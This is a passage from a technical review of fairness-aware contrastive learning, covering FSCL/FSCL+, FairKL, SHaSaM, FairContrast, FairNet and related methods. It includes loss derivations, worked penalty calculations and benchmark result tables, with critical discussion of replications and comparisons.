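The values are 0.42, 1.68 and 0.67 if we exclude each anchor from its own positives and count two views of each face. With CelebA's real proportions of attractive and unattractive men and women, SupCon's value changes from −0.08 to +0.82.

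In general, an anchor's loss changes by $2(1 - f_P)$ per unit of step, where $f_P$ is again the share of its positives that have its gender. This can't be negative, so learning gender never lowers the loss, however strongly gender correlates with the label. The SupCon result depended on how well the encoder already separates the labels, but this one doesn't, and it holds for steps of any size.

The restriction on negatives is responsible for this effect. If we removed the positives from the denominator but kept negatives of both genders, encoding gender would lower the average loss by 0.72 per unit of step, a stronger incentive than SupCon's. The loss would fall because encoding gender pushes most of a majority anchor's negatives away.

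The penalty can't make faces of the same gender less alike, on average, than faces of different genders. The average similarity within the two gender groups, minus the average similarity between them, equals half the squared distance between the groups' mean vectors, which can't be negative.

FSCL discourages the shortcut less as the correlation between label and gender grows, because the penalty comes entirely from positives of the other gender, which become rarer. If a share $p$ of each label's examples belongs to its majority gender, the average penalty is $4p(1-p)$. This is 1 in balanced data, 0.64 in the 8:2 batch and 0.19 when the majority is 95%. With a perfect correlation, $K(i)$ would be empty and the loss undefined.

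### Group-wise normalization

FSCL still takes SupCon's average over positives, so large groups keep the extra weight they had under SupCon. Park and colleagues correct this in a second version, FSCL+, with what they call group-wise normalization:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{FSCL+}} = -\sum_{y,s} \frac{1}{|G_{y,s}|} \sum_{i \in G_{y,s}} \; \sum_{s'} \frac{1}{|P_{s'}(i)|} \sum_{p \in P_{s'}(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{k \in K(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

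$G_{y,s}$ is the group of views in the batch with target label $y$ and sensitive attribute value $s$, and $P_{s'}(i)$ is the set of the anchor's positives with sensitive attribute value $s'$. The fraction is the same as in FSCL. Only the averaging changes, and it changes in two places:

- **Anchors.** The factor $1/|G_{y,s}|$ averages over the anchors in each group before adding the groups together. Two attractive men count for as much in total as eight attractive women.
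- **Positives.** The factor $1/|P_{s'}(i)|$ averages separately over the anchor's female positives and its male positives. An attractive woman's two male positives together pull on her as hard as her eight female ones.

For attractive people in the 8:2 batch, the weights shift as follows:

| Pull | FSCL | FSCL+ |
|---|---|---|
| Among attractive women | 64% | 25% |
| Between attractive women and men | 32% | 50% |
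| Among attractive men | 4% | 25% |

This also fixes the weakness in the penalty. Half of every anchor's weight now goes to positives of the other gender, so encoding gender raises the anchor's loss by 1 per unit of step. This figure is after dividing the loss by two, because FSCL+ adds two averages where FSCL has one. It is the same for majority and minority anchors however skewed the data are, as long as each batch contains examples from every group.

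To measure the effect, the researchers split the CelebA test set into eight groups by attractiveness, gender and age. For each group, they calculated how similar its embeddings were to one another and to embeddings with the other target label. They then rescaled each set of eight values to add up to one, which makes the mean 0.125. The standard deviation of the within-group similarities fell from 0.084 with FSCL to 0.038 with FSCL+, or from about two thirds of the mean to less than a third. For similarity to the other label, it fell from 0.031 to 0.024. Normalization made the clusters much more similar in compactness, but did less to even out their distance from the other label.

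In a two-dimensional plot like the SupCon one described earlier, the faces encoded by FSCL+ separated only by attractiveness instead of forming four clusters. However, such a plot can't rule out that a classifier could still recover gender.

### Results on CelebA

Park and colleagues trained the contrastive models with the set-up described earlier (ResNet-18, a temperature of 0.1, 100 passes through the data and three runs). They used 256-number embeddings, batches of 128 photographs and a learning rate of 0.1. The other methods used the same encoder and type of classifier. "Gap" is the equalized odds gap in percentage points, and accuracy is in per cent.

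| Target label | Sensitive attribute | SupCon gap | SupCon accuracy | FSCL gap | FSCL accuracy | FSCL+ gap | FSCL+ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | Gender | 30.5 | 80.5 | 11.5 | 79.1 | 6.5 | 79.1 |
| Attractive | Age | 21.7 | 80.1 | 13.0 | 79.1 | 12.4 | 79.1 |
| Big nose | Gender | 20.7 | 84.6 | 7.0 | 82.1 | 4.7 | 82.9 |
| Big nose | Age | 16.9 | 84.4 | 6.4 | 83.8 | 4.8 | 84.1 |
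| Bags under eyes | Gender | 20.8 | 84.3 | 3.8 | 82.7 | 3.0 | 83.4 |
| Bags under eyes | Age | 10.8 | 84.0 | 1.8 | 82.0 | 1.6 | 83.5 |
| Attractive and mouth slightly open | Gender | 22.8 | 74.0 | 8.1 | 74.1 | 3.6 | 74.8 |
| Big nose and bags under eyes | Gender | 12.5 | 72.7 | 6.8 | 71.1 | 2.5 | 70.8 |
| Attractive | Gender and age | 24.4 | 81.7 | 19.9 | 79.4 | 17.0 | 77.2 |

For attractiveness and gender, the large fall in the gap came with a 1.4-point drop in accuracy. Over the three runs, the gap's standard deviation was 1.3 points for SupCon and at most 0.4 for FSCL and FSCL+, so chance can't explain the difference.

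Across the nine settings, the average gap was 20.1 for SupCon, 8.7 for FSCL and 6.2 for FSCL+. Restricting the negatives accounts for about four fifths of the improvement, and normalization for the rest. Normalization lowered the gap in every setting, though in two of them (attractiveness with age, and bags under the eyes with age) the change was within the variation between runs. With normalization, accuracy rose in five settings, stayed the same in two and fell in two.

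FSCL+ was on average 1.3 points less accurate than SupCon, and for some labels there was little accuracy to lose. In CelebA's training set, about 76% of people don't have the "big nose" label and about 80% don't have "bags under eyes". If the test set is similar, a classifier that always predicted "no" would reach those accuracies with an equalized odds gap of zero. For bags under the eyes and gender, SupCon would then be a little under 5 points more accurate than that classifier, and FSCL+ was about 1 point less accurate than SupCon.

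The gaps for combined labels, 3.6 and 2.5 in the table, also aren't directly comparable with the figures for single labels. Park and colleagues turn two yes-or-no labels into one label with four classes and average the differences in prediction rates over all four. If a method moves the same share of one sensitive group's predictions from one class to another, the score with four classes is half the score with two.

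### Where FSCL+ works least well

The gap remained largest with gender and age together, at 17.0. This setting also had the largest loss of accuracy, from 81.7% to 77.2%. The next largest gap was 12.4, with attractiveness and age. Every other method in the comparison also performed poorly in these two settings.

A likely reason, which the researchers didn't test, is that these two settings have the smallest groups of any with a single target label. Only 5,364 of the 162,770 training photographs show an attractive person who isn't young, and 1,719 show an attractive man who isn't young. Those 1,719 are about 1% of the data, or between one and two photographs per batch of 128 on average. Roughly a quarter of batches would include no such man, so the unattractive older men in those batches would have no negatives and their $K(i)$ would be empty. Group-wise normalization can give the few faces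 in a small group more weight, but it doesn't give the encoder more faces to learn from.

### Comparison with other fairness methods

The paper compares FSCL+ with several methods that aren't contrastive. These are the results for attractiveness and gender:

| Method | How it works | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | No fairness correction | 27.8 | 79.6 |
| GRL | Adversarial training by gradient reversal | 24.9 | 77.2 |
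| LNL | Adversarial training that also minimises mutual information | 21.8 | 79.9 |
| FD-VAE | Splits the embedding into parts and discards the sensitive one | 15.1 | 76.9 |
| MFD | Fair distillation | 7.4 | 78.0 |
| Group DRO, standard | Minimises the loss of the worst-off group | 21.3 | 76.3 |
| Group DRO, strong regularisation and group adjustments | As above, with corrections for overfitting and group size | 8.0 | 77.1 |
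| Group DRO, stopped early | As above, with shorter training | 4.0 | 74.7 |
| FSCL+ | Fair contrastive loss with normalization | 6.5 | 79.1 |

The closest competing method is MFD, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher. It makes the student's features for each sensitive group match the distribution of the teacher's features averaged over all groups. Its gap was 0.9 points larger than that of FSCL+ and its accuracy was 1.1 points lower, so FSCL+ has a modest advantage on this task.

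Early-stopped Group DRO was fairer than FSCL+, with a gap of 4.0, but it was 4.4 points less accurate. Park and colleagues conclude that their method has the better trade-off. Most people would probably agree, but someone who cared only about the gap would choose Group DRO.

The paper gives results for all nine settings, except for Group DRO, which it covers only for attractiveness and gender. In every setting, FSCL+ had a smaller gap than the fairest rival and was at least as accurate. MFD's small gaps for big noses and bags under the eyes (between 5.2 and 8.7) are less impressive than they look, because its accuracy of 78% to 79% was close to what a classifier would get by always answering "no".

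### UTK Face, and Dogs and Cats

CelebA's test set has much the same correlations as its training set, so a classifier that uses gender to guess attractiveness will often be right. FSCL+ may lose some accuracy on CelebA because it makes fewer of these correct guesses. The paper also includes two balanced test sets, which avoid this problem.

On UTK Face, the target label is gender, and the sensitive attribute is either ethnicity (Caucasian or not) or age (over 35 or not). Park and colleagues trained on 10,000 photographs, using the bias ratios described earlier (two, three and four to one), and tested on 2,400.

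With ethnicity as the attribute, the researchers' losses had the smallest gaps at every ratio, and their advantage over the other methods grew as the ratio rose. Their accuracy stayed close to SupCon's. With age as the attribute, FSCL+ was both the fairest and the most accurate method at every ratio. FD-VAE came close to plain FSCL in fairness but was much less accurate.

Based on the penalty calculation, normalization should matter more as bias increases. FSCL's average penalty for encoding the sensitive attribute is 0.89 at a ratio of two to one, 0.75 at three to one and 0.64 at four to one, while the penalty for FSCL+ stays at 1.

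In the Dogs and Cats benchmark, the target label is the species and the "sensitive" attribute is fur colour. The training set had five times as many black cats as white cats, and five times as many white dogs as black dogs. In the original version, every training cat was dark and every training dog was bright. Park and colleagues changed this because they considered the task almost unsolvable with one colour label per image. FSCL also couldn't have been trained on the original version, because no anchor would have had a negative of its own colour.

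FSCL and FSCL+ removed more of the colour bias than any other method in the comparison. FSCL, FSCL+ and MFD were also more accurate than the baselines they build on. On a balanced test set, a classifier that relies on colour makes mistakes with white cats and black dogs, so fairness and accuracy improve together.

### Does FSCL+ combine with other methods?

Park and colleagues tested whether an adversary could remove any gender information that a fair contrastive loss does not remove. They tried this at both stages of training, again on attractiveness and gender. They also tried adding artificial training images.

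| Addition | SupCon gap | SupCon accuracy | FSCL+ gap | FSCL+ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 80.5 | 6.5 | 79.1 |
| Adversary while training the encoder | 21.0 | 76.6 | 9.0 | 79.2 |
| Adversary while training the classifier, encoder not frozen | 20.0 | 77.2 | 20.5 | 77.8 |
| Artificial images | not tested | not tested | 4.2 | 79.6 |

Adding an adversary while training the encoder made SupCon fairer but lowered its accuracy by almost 4 points. Its fairness gap was still more than three times that of FSCL+ alone, and it was less accurate than FSCL+. Adding the same adversary to FSCL+ made it slightly less fair.

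In the other adversarial experiment, the researchers kept training the encoder in the second stage, using cross-entropy and an adversary. The FSCL+ gap tripled to 20.5, almost the same as SupCon's 20.0 after the same treatment. They infer that the second stage almost entirely relearned the embedding. Fine-tuning a fair encoder on a new task with cross-entropy can therefore bring the bias back, and an adversary may not be enough to stop it.

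The artificial images came from a method that Vikram Ramaswamy and colleagues published in 2021. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that produces realistic pictures, to generate faces in which the target label and the sensitive attribute are no longer correlated. With cross-entropy training, adding these faces to the training data lowered the gap only from 27.8 to 24.1. With FSCL+, it lowered the gap from 6.5 to 4.2 and raised accuracy to 79.6%, the paper's best combination of the two for this task. The methods plausibly complement each other because the added faces weaken the correlation in the data, while FSCL+ discourages the encoder from using what remains.

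In all these experiments, every training image has both a target label and a sensitive attribute label. The paper describes the need for sensitive labels as a limitation, and it also tests variants for data without target labels or with few sensitive labels.

### Later tests of FSCL

Newer work has used FSCL+ mainly as a baseline to beat. The most informative test comes from Nicollier and colleagues in 2026, who trained it on two of the same CelebA tasks and fitted a logistic regression to the frozen embeddings. FSCL+ again had a smaller gap than cross-entropy, but the improvement was much smaller than in 2022:

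| Task | Test | Cross-entropy gap | FSCL+ gap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, gender | Park and colleagues, 2022 | 27.8 | 6.5 | 77% |
| Attractive, gender | Nicollier and colleagues, 2026 | 21.4 | 16.6 | 22% |
| Big nose, gender | Park and colleagues, 2022 | 17.6 | 4.7 | 73% |
| Big nose, gender | Nicollier and colleagues, 2026 | 24.6 | 12.4 | 50% |

The two teams may calculate the gaps differently, so the gaps may not be comparable. But a formula that only rescaled every gap would leave the percentage reductions unchanged, so something else probably differs too. The two tests may have reached different points on the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness. For attractiveness, FSCL+ had an accuracy of 82.5% in the newer test, as high as cross-entropy's 82.4% and well above the 79.1% it had in the 2022 test. It may have kept some of the accuracy, and the unfairness,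 that comes from using gender.

FSCL+ did not help on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs in which the background (water or land) is correlated with the type of bird. Nicollier and colleagues measured a gap of 34.3 for FSCL+ and 33.8 for cross-entropy, and FSCL+ was 4.4 points less accurate. The method's success with fur colour evidently doesn't extend to every kind of visual bias.

Majee and Iyer's 2026 paper marks its FSCL+ results with ResNet-18 as a re-implementation, but they shouldn't count as a replication of the 2022 results. They match the original results to the last printed digit, including the standard deviations, in all eight settings that the two papers share. Independent training runs would almost never match so exactly.

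In the SHaSaM paper's tests with a vision transformer, a newer type of encoder that processes an image as a sequence of patches, FSCL had a gap of 5.7 and an accuracy of 79.9% on attractiveness and gender. For bags under the eyes, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 87.7% and the gap hardly changed, so the loss can also work with an encoder other than ResNet-18. The paper's own method, SHaSaM, did slightly better than FSCL+ when using the original encoder, with a gap of 5.5 and an accuracy of 81.3%. For gender and age together, SHaSaM reduced the gap only from 17.0 to 14.6, so that setting remains difficult.

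Majee and Iyer also report other fairness measures for attractiveness and gender. The equal opportunity gap was 14.4 points for an ordinary model and 0.8 for FSCL+. The demographic parity gap fell much less, from 32 points to 26. (In CelebA's training set, 68% of women and 28% of men have the "attractive" label, so even a perfect classifier would have a parity gap of about 40 points.)

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) raises a more general doubt about comparisons of this kind. The researchers tested FSCL and other fairness methods on seven image collections. They first tuned ordinary training carefully, choosing the model that came closest to the best accuracy seen for each sensitive group, then looked for fairness methods that narrowed the accuracy gap between groups without making any group worse off. Most did not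 significantly outperform the tuned baseline once accuracy was taken into account, whereas data augmentation often improved both fairness and accuracy. The finding applies to the methods collectively and doesn't single out FSCL.

Tan and colleagues found that the optimiser and its learning rate clearly affected both fairness and accuracy, and they warn that using the same settings for every method can make comparisons unfair. Park and colleagues used one optimiser, one batch size and one learning rate for every model, although they tuned settings specific to some rival methods. For attractiveness and gender, Park and colleagues' cross-entropy baseline was less fair and less accurate than that of Nicollier and colleagues. A stronger baseline might have made the advantage of FSCL+ look smaller in 2022 too.

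## How else can pairs be chosen when both kinds of label are known?

FSCL uses the sensitive attribute to restrict an anchor's negatives, but other methods use the same two labels differently. In 2021, a year before FSCL, Shen and colleagues published a method that keeps the SupCon loss unchanged and subtracts a second contrastive loss, which treats the sensitive attribute as the target label.

### Subtracting a loss on the sensitive attribute

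The full loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{sensitive}})$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the classifier's cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$ is the SupCon loss, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. In $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sensitive}}$, an anchor's positives are all the examples that share its sensitive attribute value. Minimising that term would gather women in one cluster and men in another, but because the term has a minus sign, training mixes the two groups instead.

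Both contrastive losses have the same denominator, the anchor's total similarity to everything else in the batch, so it cancels in the subtraction. For anchor $i$, this leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target},i} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{sensitive},i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\bar{s}_i^{\,\text{attribute}} - \bar{s}_i^{\,\text{label}}\right)$$

where $\bar{s}_i^{\,\text{attribute}}$ is the anchor's average similarity to examples with its sensitive attribute value, and $\bar{s}_i^{\,\text{label}}$ is its average similarity to examples with its target label. With a smiling woman as the anchor, the parts act as follows:

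| Compared with | Label part | Attribute part | Combined, if women and smiling people are equally common | FSCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling women | pulls | pushes | cancels out | pulls |
| Smiling men | pulls | no effect | pulls | pulls |
| Unsmiling women | no effect | pushes | pushes | pushes |
| Unsmiling men | no effect | no effect | no effect | no direct effect |

The two methods differ in the first row. FSCL always pulls smiling women together. The subtracted loss also pulls them together because they share a target label, but it pushes them apart because they are all women. The push and pull cancel when the batch has as many women as smiling people. If smiling people outnumber women, the push is stronger and smiling women end up further apart.

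They also weight negatives differently. FSCL gives most weight to the negatives closest to the anchor, while the subtracted loss weights every woman in the batch equally.

Both losses penalize the encoder equally for learning gender. In the step calculation used for SupCon and FSCL, a step of one unit raises the anchor's average similarity to people of its own gender by 1 and changes its average similarity to people with its label by $2f_P - 1$. The difference is $2(1-f_P)$, the same penalty as FSCL's.

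### Results on four datasets

Shen and colleagues took features from a frozen network, such as the language model BERT for text, and trained a two-layer encoder on them. They applied the contrastive losses directly to the encoder's output, without a projection head. The table compares ordinary cross-entropy training (CE) with their method (Con), averaged over ten runs. "Gap" is the root mean square gap in true positive rates, and leakage is a linear attacker's accuracy on the embedding. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

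| Task | Sensitive attribute | Accuracy, CE | Accuracy, Con | Gap, CE | Gap, Con | Leakage, CE | Leakage, Con |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | Race, inferred from dialect | 72.1 | 75.8 | 40.2 | 13.9 | 85.8 | 55.8 |
| Hate speech in tweets | Age | 85.0 | 83.6 | 18.0 | 13.5 | 62.7 | 52.8 |
| 28 occupations from biographies | Gender | 82.2 | 81.7 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 99.2 | 75.2 |
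| 12 activities in photographs | Gender | 59.0 | 57.1 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 72.8 | 64.4 |

The design of the data helps explain why the sentiment result is by far the best. In the training set, 80% of the tweets in African American English are happy and 80% of those in Standard American English are sad. The test set has no such correlation, so discarding dialect as a shortcut improves both fairness and accuracy, as with the cats and dogs. On hate speech, where the training and test sets have the same distribution, accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

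One older method trains the encoder against three adversaries. Another, iterative null-space projection, repeatedly fits a linear classifier for the sensitive attribute and removes from the embedding the direction that classifier uses. On tweet sentiment, the gap was 30.6 with the adversaries and 36.8 with projection, both far worse than the contrastive method's 13.9. On the other three tasks, the contrastive method was not clearly better. Projection matched its gap on hate speech (13.4) and had lower leakage on activities (60.1%).

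### Why did the gap persist with 28 occupations?

On occupations, the embedding leaked much less gender, but the gap in true positive rates didn't fall. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes. In their view, more classes are harder to separate, and once the examples of each class are scattered, contrastive learning does less to reduce bias. They tested the idea by keeping only nurses and surgeons:

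| Training on nurses and surgeons | Accuracy | Gap | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 96.6 | 16.7 | 99.1 |
| Null-space projection | 96.6 | 15.8 | 92.5 |
| Three adversaries | 96.4 | 10.4 | 90.0 |
| Contrastive method | 94.6 | 4.9 | 85.6 |

With two classes, the contrastive method reduced the gap by more than two thirds. Leakage remained high, presumably because most nurses in the data are women and most surgeons are men. Leakage from the classifier's output scores was also 85.6%, so a linear attacker predicted gender no better from the embedding than from those scores.

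The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes, however. Going from 28 occupations to two also made the task much easier. With all 28 options available, the cross-entropy model classified only 73.6% of nurses and surgeons correctly. The change also removed most of the data and left two jobs with unusually strong gender stereotypes. The researchers don't report how their method did on nurses and surgeons within the 28-class task, so we can't tell how much the change helped. A better test would increase the number of occupations gradually, with similar gender ratios in each.

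Their results for a two-stage version, in which the encoder learns only from the contrastive terms and a classifier is trained afterwards, complicate the explanation. On all 28 occupations, its gap was 7.4, so the contrastive terms can produce a small gap even with many classes. But its accuracy was only 56.6%, and an inaccurate classifier can have a small gap for that reason alone.

The simplified formula may explain why accuracy fell. The contrastive part is at its minimum when each occupation is mapped to a single point and the average embedding is zero for women and for men. An encoder could do this by putting some occupations at one point and all the others at the opposite point, as long as each point had half the women and half the men. The contrastive part therefore doesn't require 28 separate clusters, so cross-entropy has to create them. This can't be the whole explanation, though,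 because the two-stage version lost little accuracy on the 12 activities (57.7%, versus 59.0% for cross-entropy).

### Equalising distances

Barbano and colleagues (2022) instead add a penalty when distances depend on the sensitive attribute, without changing how positives and negatives are chosen. They call the attribute a bias because it may be a background colour or texture as well as gender.

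They begin with a contrastive loss that has an explicit margin $\epsilon$:

$$-\sum_{p} \log \frac{\exp(s_p)}{\exp(s_p - \epsilon) + \sum_{n} \exp(s_n)}$$

$s_p$ is the anchor's similarity to a positive and $s_n$ its similarity to a negative. The loss encourages every positive to be more similar to the anchor than every negative is, by at least $\epsilon$. Its denominator leaves out the other positives, which SupCon's includes. Barbano and colleagues show that including them also requires all positives to be equally similar to the anchor. They argue that in very biased data, training meets this requirement mostly for the easy positives, which share the anchor's attribute, and neglects the rest.

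A margin isn't enough to remove bias. Suppose every smiling person is closer to one smiling woman than any unsmiling person is, by a wide margin. Within both the smiling and unsmiling groups, all the women could still be closer to her than the men are. The contrastive loss would be low, but the embedding would clearly encode gender.

Their regulariser, FairKL, penalises this ordering. For each anchor, take the distances to the positives that share its attribute, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the distances to the positives that don't, with mean $\mu'$ and variance $\sigma'^2$. The penalty is

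$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu')^2}{\sigma'^2} - \log\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma'^2} - 1\right]$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two normal distributions, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the means and variances both match. The same penalty applies to the negatives. Training minimises the contrastive loss plus $\lambda\mathcal{R}$, where $\lambda$ is a weight.

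For example, if smiling women are at an average distance of 0.4 from the anchor and smiling men at 0.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is 2. If the averages are equal but the standard deviations are 0.1 for women and 0.2 for men, the penalty is about 0.32. An earlier regulariser called EnD (2021) compares only the averages, so it would miss this difference in spread.

The main benchmark was Biased-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. Each digit nearly always has its own background colour in the training set, but colour is unrelated to the digit in the test set. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

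| Share of training digits with the usual colour | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.8 | 62.5 | 79.5 | 90.8 |
| Margin loss alone | 33.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 91.2 |
| EnD | 59.5 | 82.7 | 94.0 | 94.8 |
| Cross-entropy with FairKL | 79.9 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 95.9 |
| Margin loss with FairKL | 90.5 | 96.2 | 97.0 | 97.9 |

When only one digit in a thousand has an unusual colour, a model trained with cross-entropy alone is barely more accurate than guessing, which would score 10%. Adding FairKL, which equalises the distances, raises accuracy to 79.9%, and the margin loss adds another 10 points. So most of the improvement comes from FairKL rather than the choice of contrastive loss.

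FSCL would do little to keep the encoder from learning colour in this setting. With so few exceptions, its penalty would average about 0.004 per unit of step, compared with 0.64 in the 8:2 batch. FairKL compares averages, so its penalty doesn't shrink as exceptions become rarer, as long as a batch contains some.

The gains were smaller on more realistic images. One test used face photographs in which nearly all the women were young and nearly all the men were older. Accuracy rose from 56.9% with ordinary training to 64.8%, while the best competing method reached 63.9%. On small photographs of objects with artificial textures, accuracy rose from 23.1% to 33.3% when 0.5% of the training images broke the pattern. When 2% or 5% broke it, a competing method was slightly ahead.

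Barbano and colleagues report only accuracy. Higher accuracy on a balanced test set suggests that the classifier makes fewer mistakes on unusual combinations, but accuracy doesn't measure how the errors are divided between women and men, so their results can't be compared with the equalized odds gaps of FSCL.

### Does it help to pick the hardest pairs?

Majee and Iyer's SHaSaM selects the hardest positives and negatives for training. For every 16 anchors from one sensitive group, it picks 16 positives from the other group that are very unlike the anchors, and 16 negatives from the anchors' own group that are very similar to them. Every batch is therefore balanced, no matter how skewed the data are.

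The researchers tested the method's selection step and custom loss separately on CelebA, with attractiveness as the target label. Each cell shows the equalized odds gap, followed by accuracy.

| Selection | Loss | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | SupCon | 30.5 / 80.5 | 21.7 / 80.1 |
| Hardest pairs | SupCon | 24.6 / 81.5 | 14.3 / 81.0 |
| Random | FSCL+ | 6.5 / 79.1 | 12.4 / 79.1 |
| Hardest pairs | FSCL+ | 5.9 / 79.0 | 9.9 / 79.3 |
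| Random | SHaSaM | 5.7 / 80.3 | 9.0 / 79.4 |
| Hardest pairs | SHaSaM | 5.6 / 81.3 | 9.9 / 79.6 |

For gender, the loss matters far more than how batches are selected. SupCon still has a gap of 24.6 with carefully chosen batches, while a fair loss reduces the gap to about 6 even with random ones. For age, selection makes more difference to SupCon and FSCL+, but SHaSaM's own loss has a smaller gap without selection. Selection does seem to reduce the number of passes through the data that training needs, since SHaSaM matched FSCL+ in fewer, though each pass may take longer.

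### Pairing people across sensitive groups in tabular data

In a table of personal data, one outcome is often clearly better for the person, such as getting a loan or having a high income. *FairContrast*, which Tayebi and colleagues published in 2025, uses this asymmetry to choose positives. If the anchor has the favourable outcome and belongs to the privileged sensitive group, the method draws a positive with the same outcome from the other group. For example, it pairs a high-earning man with a high-earning woman. Every other anchor gets a positive with the same outcome from its own sensitive group, so a low-earning woman is paired with another low-earning woman.

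In the supervised version, the negatives are people with a different outcome. In the other version, which the paper calls unsupervised, everyone else in the batch is a negative. The name is a little misleading, since this version also needs outcomes and sensitive attributes to choose the pairs.

The researchers used three datasets. Adult has 48,842 people, with income above $50,000 as the target label and gender as the sensitive attribute. German Credit has 1,000 people and concerns loan repayment, with age as the sensitive attribute. Heritage Health has about 50,000 patients and concerns a measure of mortality risk, with age again as the sensitive attribute. The table shows average accuracy in per cent and the largest demographic parity gap over five runs.

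| Data | Accuracy, ordinary network | Parity gap, ordinary network | Accuracy, FairContrast supervised | Parity gap, FairContrast supervised | Parity gap, FairContrast unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.5 | 0.186 | 84.4 | 0.026 | 0.120 |
| German Credit | 78.5 | 0.313 | 78.0 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Heritage Health | 84.6 | 0.647 | 84.3 | 0.414 | 0.441 |

On Adult, the parity gap fell by 86% with almost no loss of accuracy, a much better trade-off than any competing method achieved. The German Credit result looks even better but is based on little data. Even in a test set of 200 people split evenly by age, changing one decision would move the gap by 0.01. On Heritage Health, a large gap remained.

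To explain why the method works, the paper offers a theorem that the loss penalises any information about the sensitive attribute beyond what the outcome reveals. But the equation from which the paper derives this theorem has the opposite sign, so positives from the anchor's own sensitive group reward such information. The step calculation agrees with the equation. Encoding gender lowers an anchor's loss when its positive always shares its gender, which under this pairing rule is the case for all anchors except privileged people with favourable outcomes.

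The case for FairContrast rests on its experiments, which measure only demographic parity. Tayebi and colleagues say that the pairing rule also supports equal opportunity, because it brings together people with the same favourable outcome, but they don't report the true positive rates needed to check this.

### Correcting only some examples

The methods described so far train the encoder in the same way for everyone. *FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) starts with an already trained model and corrects it only for the people it serves badly. When the sensitive attribute isn't available at test time, a small detector uses one of the model's internal representations to estimate whether an example belongs to the minority sensitive group. The model adds a correction to its weights for that example only if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

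The correction uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to adjust a large model cheaply. It adds the product of two small matrices to a layer's weight matrix, so training has to set far fewer numbers than the full matrix contains. A contrastive loss trains these adapter weights:

$$\max\big(0,\; D(z_a, z_p) - D(z_a, z_n) + m\big)$$

$D$ is the distance between two representations and $m$ is a margin. The anchor $z_a$ is a minority example. The positive $z_p$ is the average representation of majority examples with the same target label, and the negative $z_n$ is the average for majority examples with a different target label. Both averages come from the original model and stay fixed. The loss falls to zero when the anchor is closer to the positive than to the negative by at least $m$. Training therefore moves minority examples towards the majority average for their own target label.

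Being selective protects accuracy as long as the detector is good enough. Let $p$ be the minority's share of the data, and let TPR and FPR be the shares of minority and majority examples that trigger the correction. If the correction helps the minority, overall accuracy doesn't fall as long as

$$\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} \ge \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{accuracy the majority would lose}}{\text{accuracy the minority would gain}}$$

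Here "would lose" and "would gain" refer to the effect of applying the correction to everyone. Suppose the minority is 10% of the data and would gain 10 points. If the majority would lose 1 point, the ratio has to be at least 0.9, which even random guessing achieves. If the majority would lose 5 points, the ratio has to be at least 4.5. On CelebA, the detector's ratio was about 27.

Zhou and colleagues used CelebA with gender as the target label and blond hair as the sensitive attribute, which is an unusual choice. They also used MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other, and treated negation words such as "not" as the sensitive attribute. Both are tests of misleading correlations, not of discrimination against a protected group. The version below is given the attribute of every example, including at test time, so it doesn't need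 a detector. Group DRO needs the attribute only in training.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Lowest accuracy in any sensitive group | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Ordinary training | 95.8 | 77.9 | 10.6 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 94.0 | 87.4 | 4.7 |
| CelebA | FairNet | 95.9 | 88.2 | 3.8 |
| MultiNLI | Ordinary training | 82.6 | 67.3 | 12.5 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 80.8 | 78.2 | 5.5 |
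| MultiNLI | FairNet | 82.6 | 78.5 | 4.7 |

FairNet was only slightly fairer than Group DRO, but it matched the accuracy of ordinary training, whereas Group DRO lost about 2 points. Part of this advantage may come from using the attribute at test time. In many applications that information is missing, or an organisation may not want to treat people differently because of it.

The contrastive loss accounts for most of the reduction in the gap. When the researchers trained the same adapter weights on CelebA with cross-entropy instead, accuracy was unchanged, but the gap was 8.2 instead of 3.8. Correcting examples selectively preserves accuracy. In a version with a detector, correcting only the flagged examples gave 95.9% accuracy and a gap of 5.8, while correcting every example gave 94.1% and 4.8.

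A third dataset, HateXplain, is closer to the usual concerns about fairness. It contains social media posts that may be hateful, labeled with the communities they target. Zhou and colleagues added a correction for race and then one for gender, using a version of the method that needs these attributes only in training. With BERT, the gap for race fell from 20.1 to 9.8 and that for gender from 12.9 to 8.2, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. With a smaller language model, the gap for race fell less, from 26.5 to 23.0, and the demographic parity gap for gender grew from 7.4 to 12.9.

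### Face recognition, where each person is a class

A face recognition system computes an embedding for each of two photographs and classifies them as showing the same person if the similarity between the embeddings exceeds a threshold. The target label is the person's identity, so a training set may have tens of thousands of classes.

When an anchor's positives are photographs of the same person, they all have the same ethnicity label, so none comes from another sensitive group. FSCL's penalty for encoding the attribute, $2(1-f_P)$, is then zero. Restricting negatives to the anchor's own sensitive group still removes the reward for encoding ethnicity, but nothing pushes the encoder to discard it.

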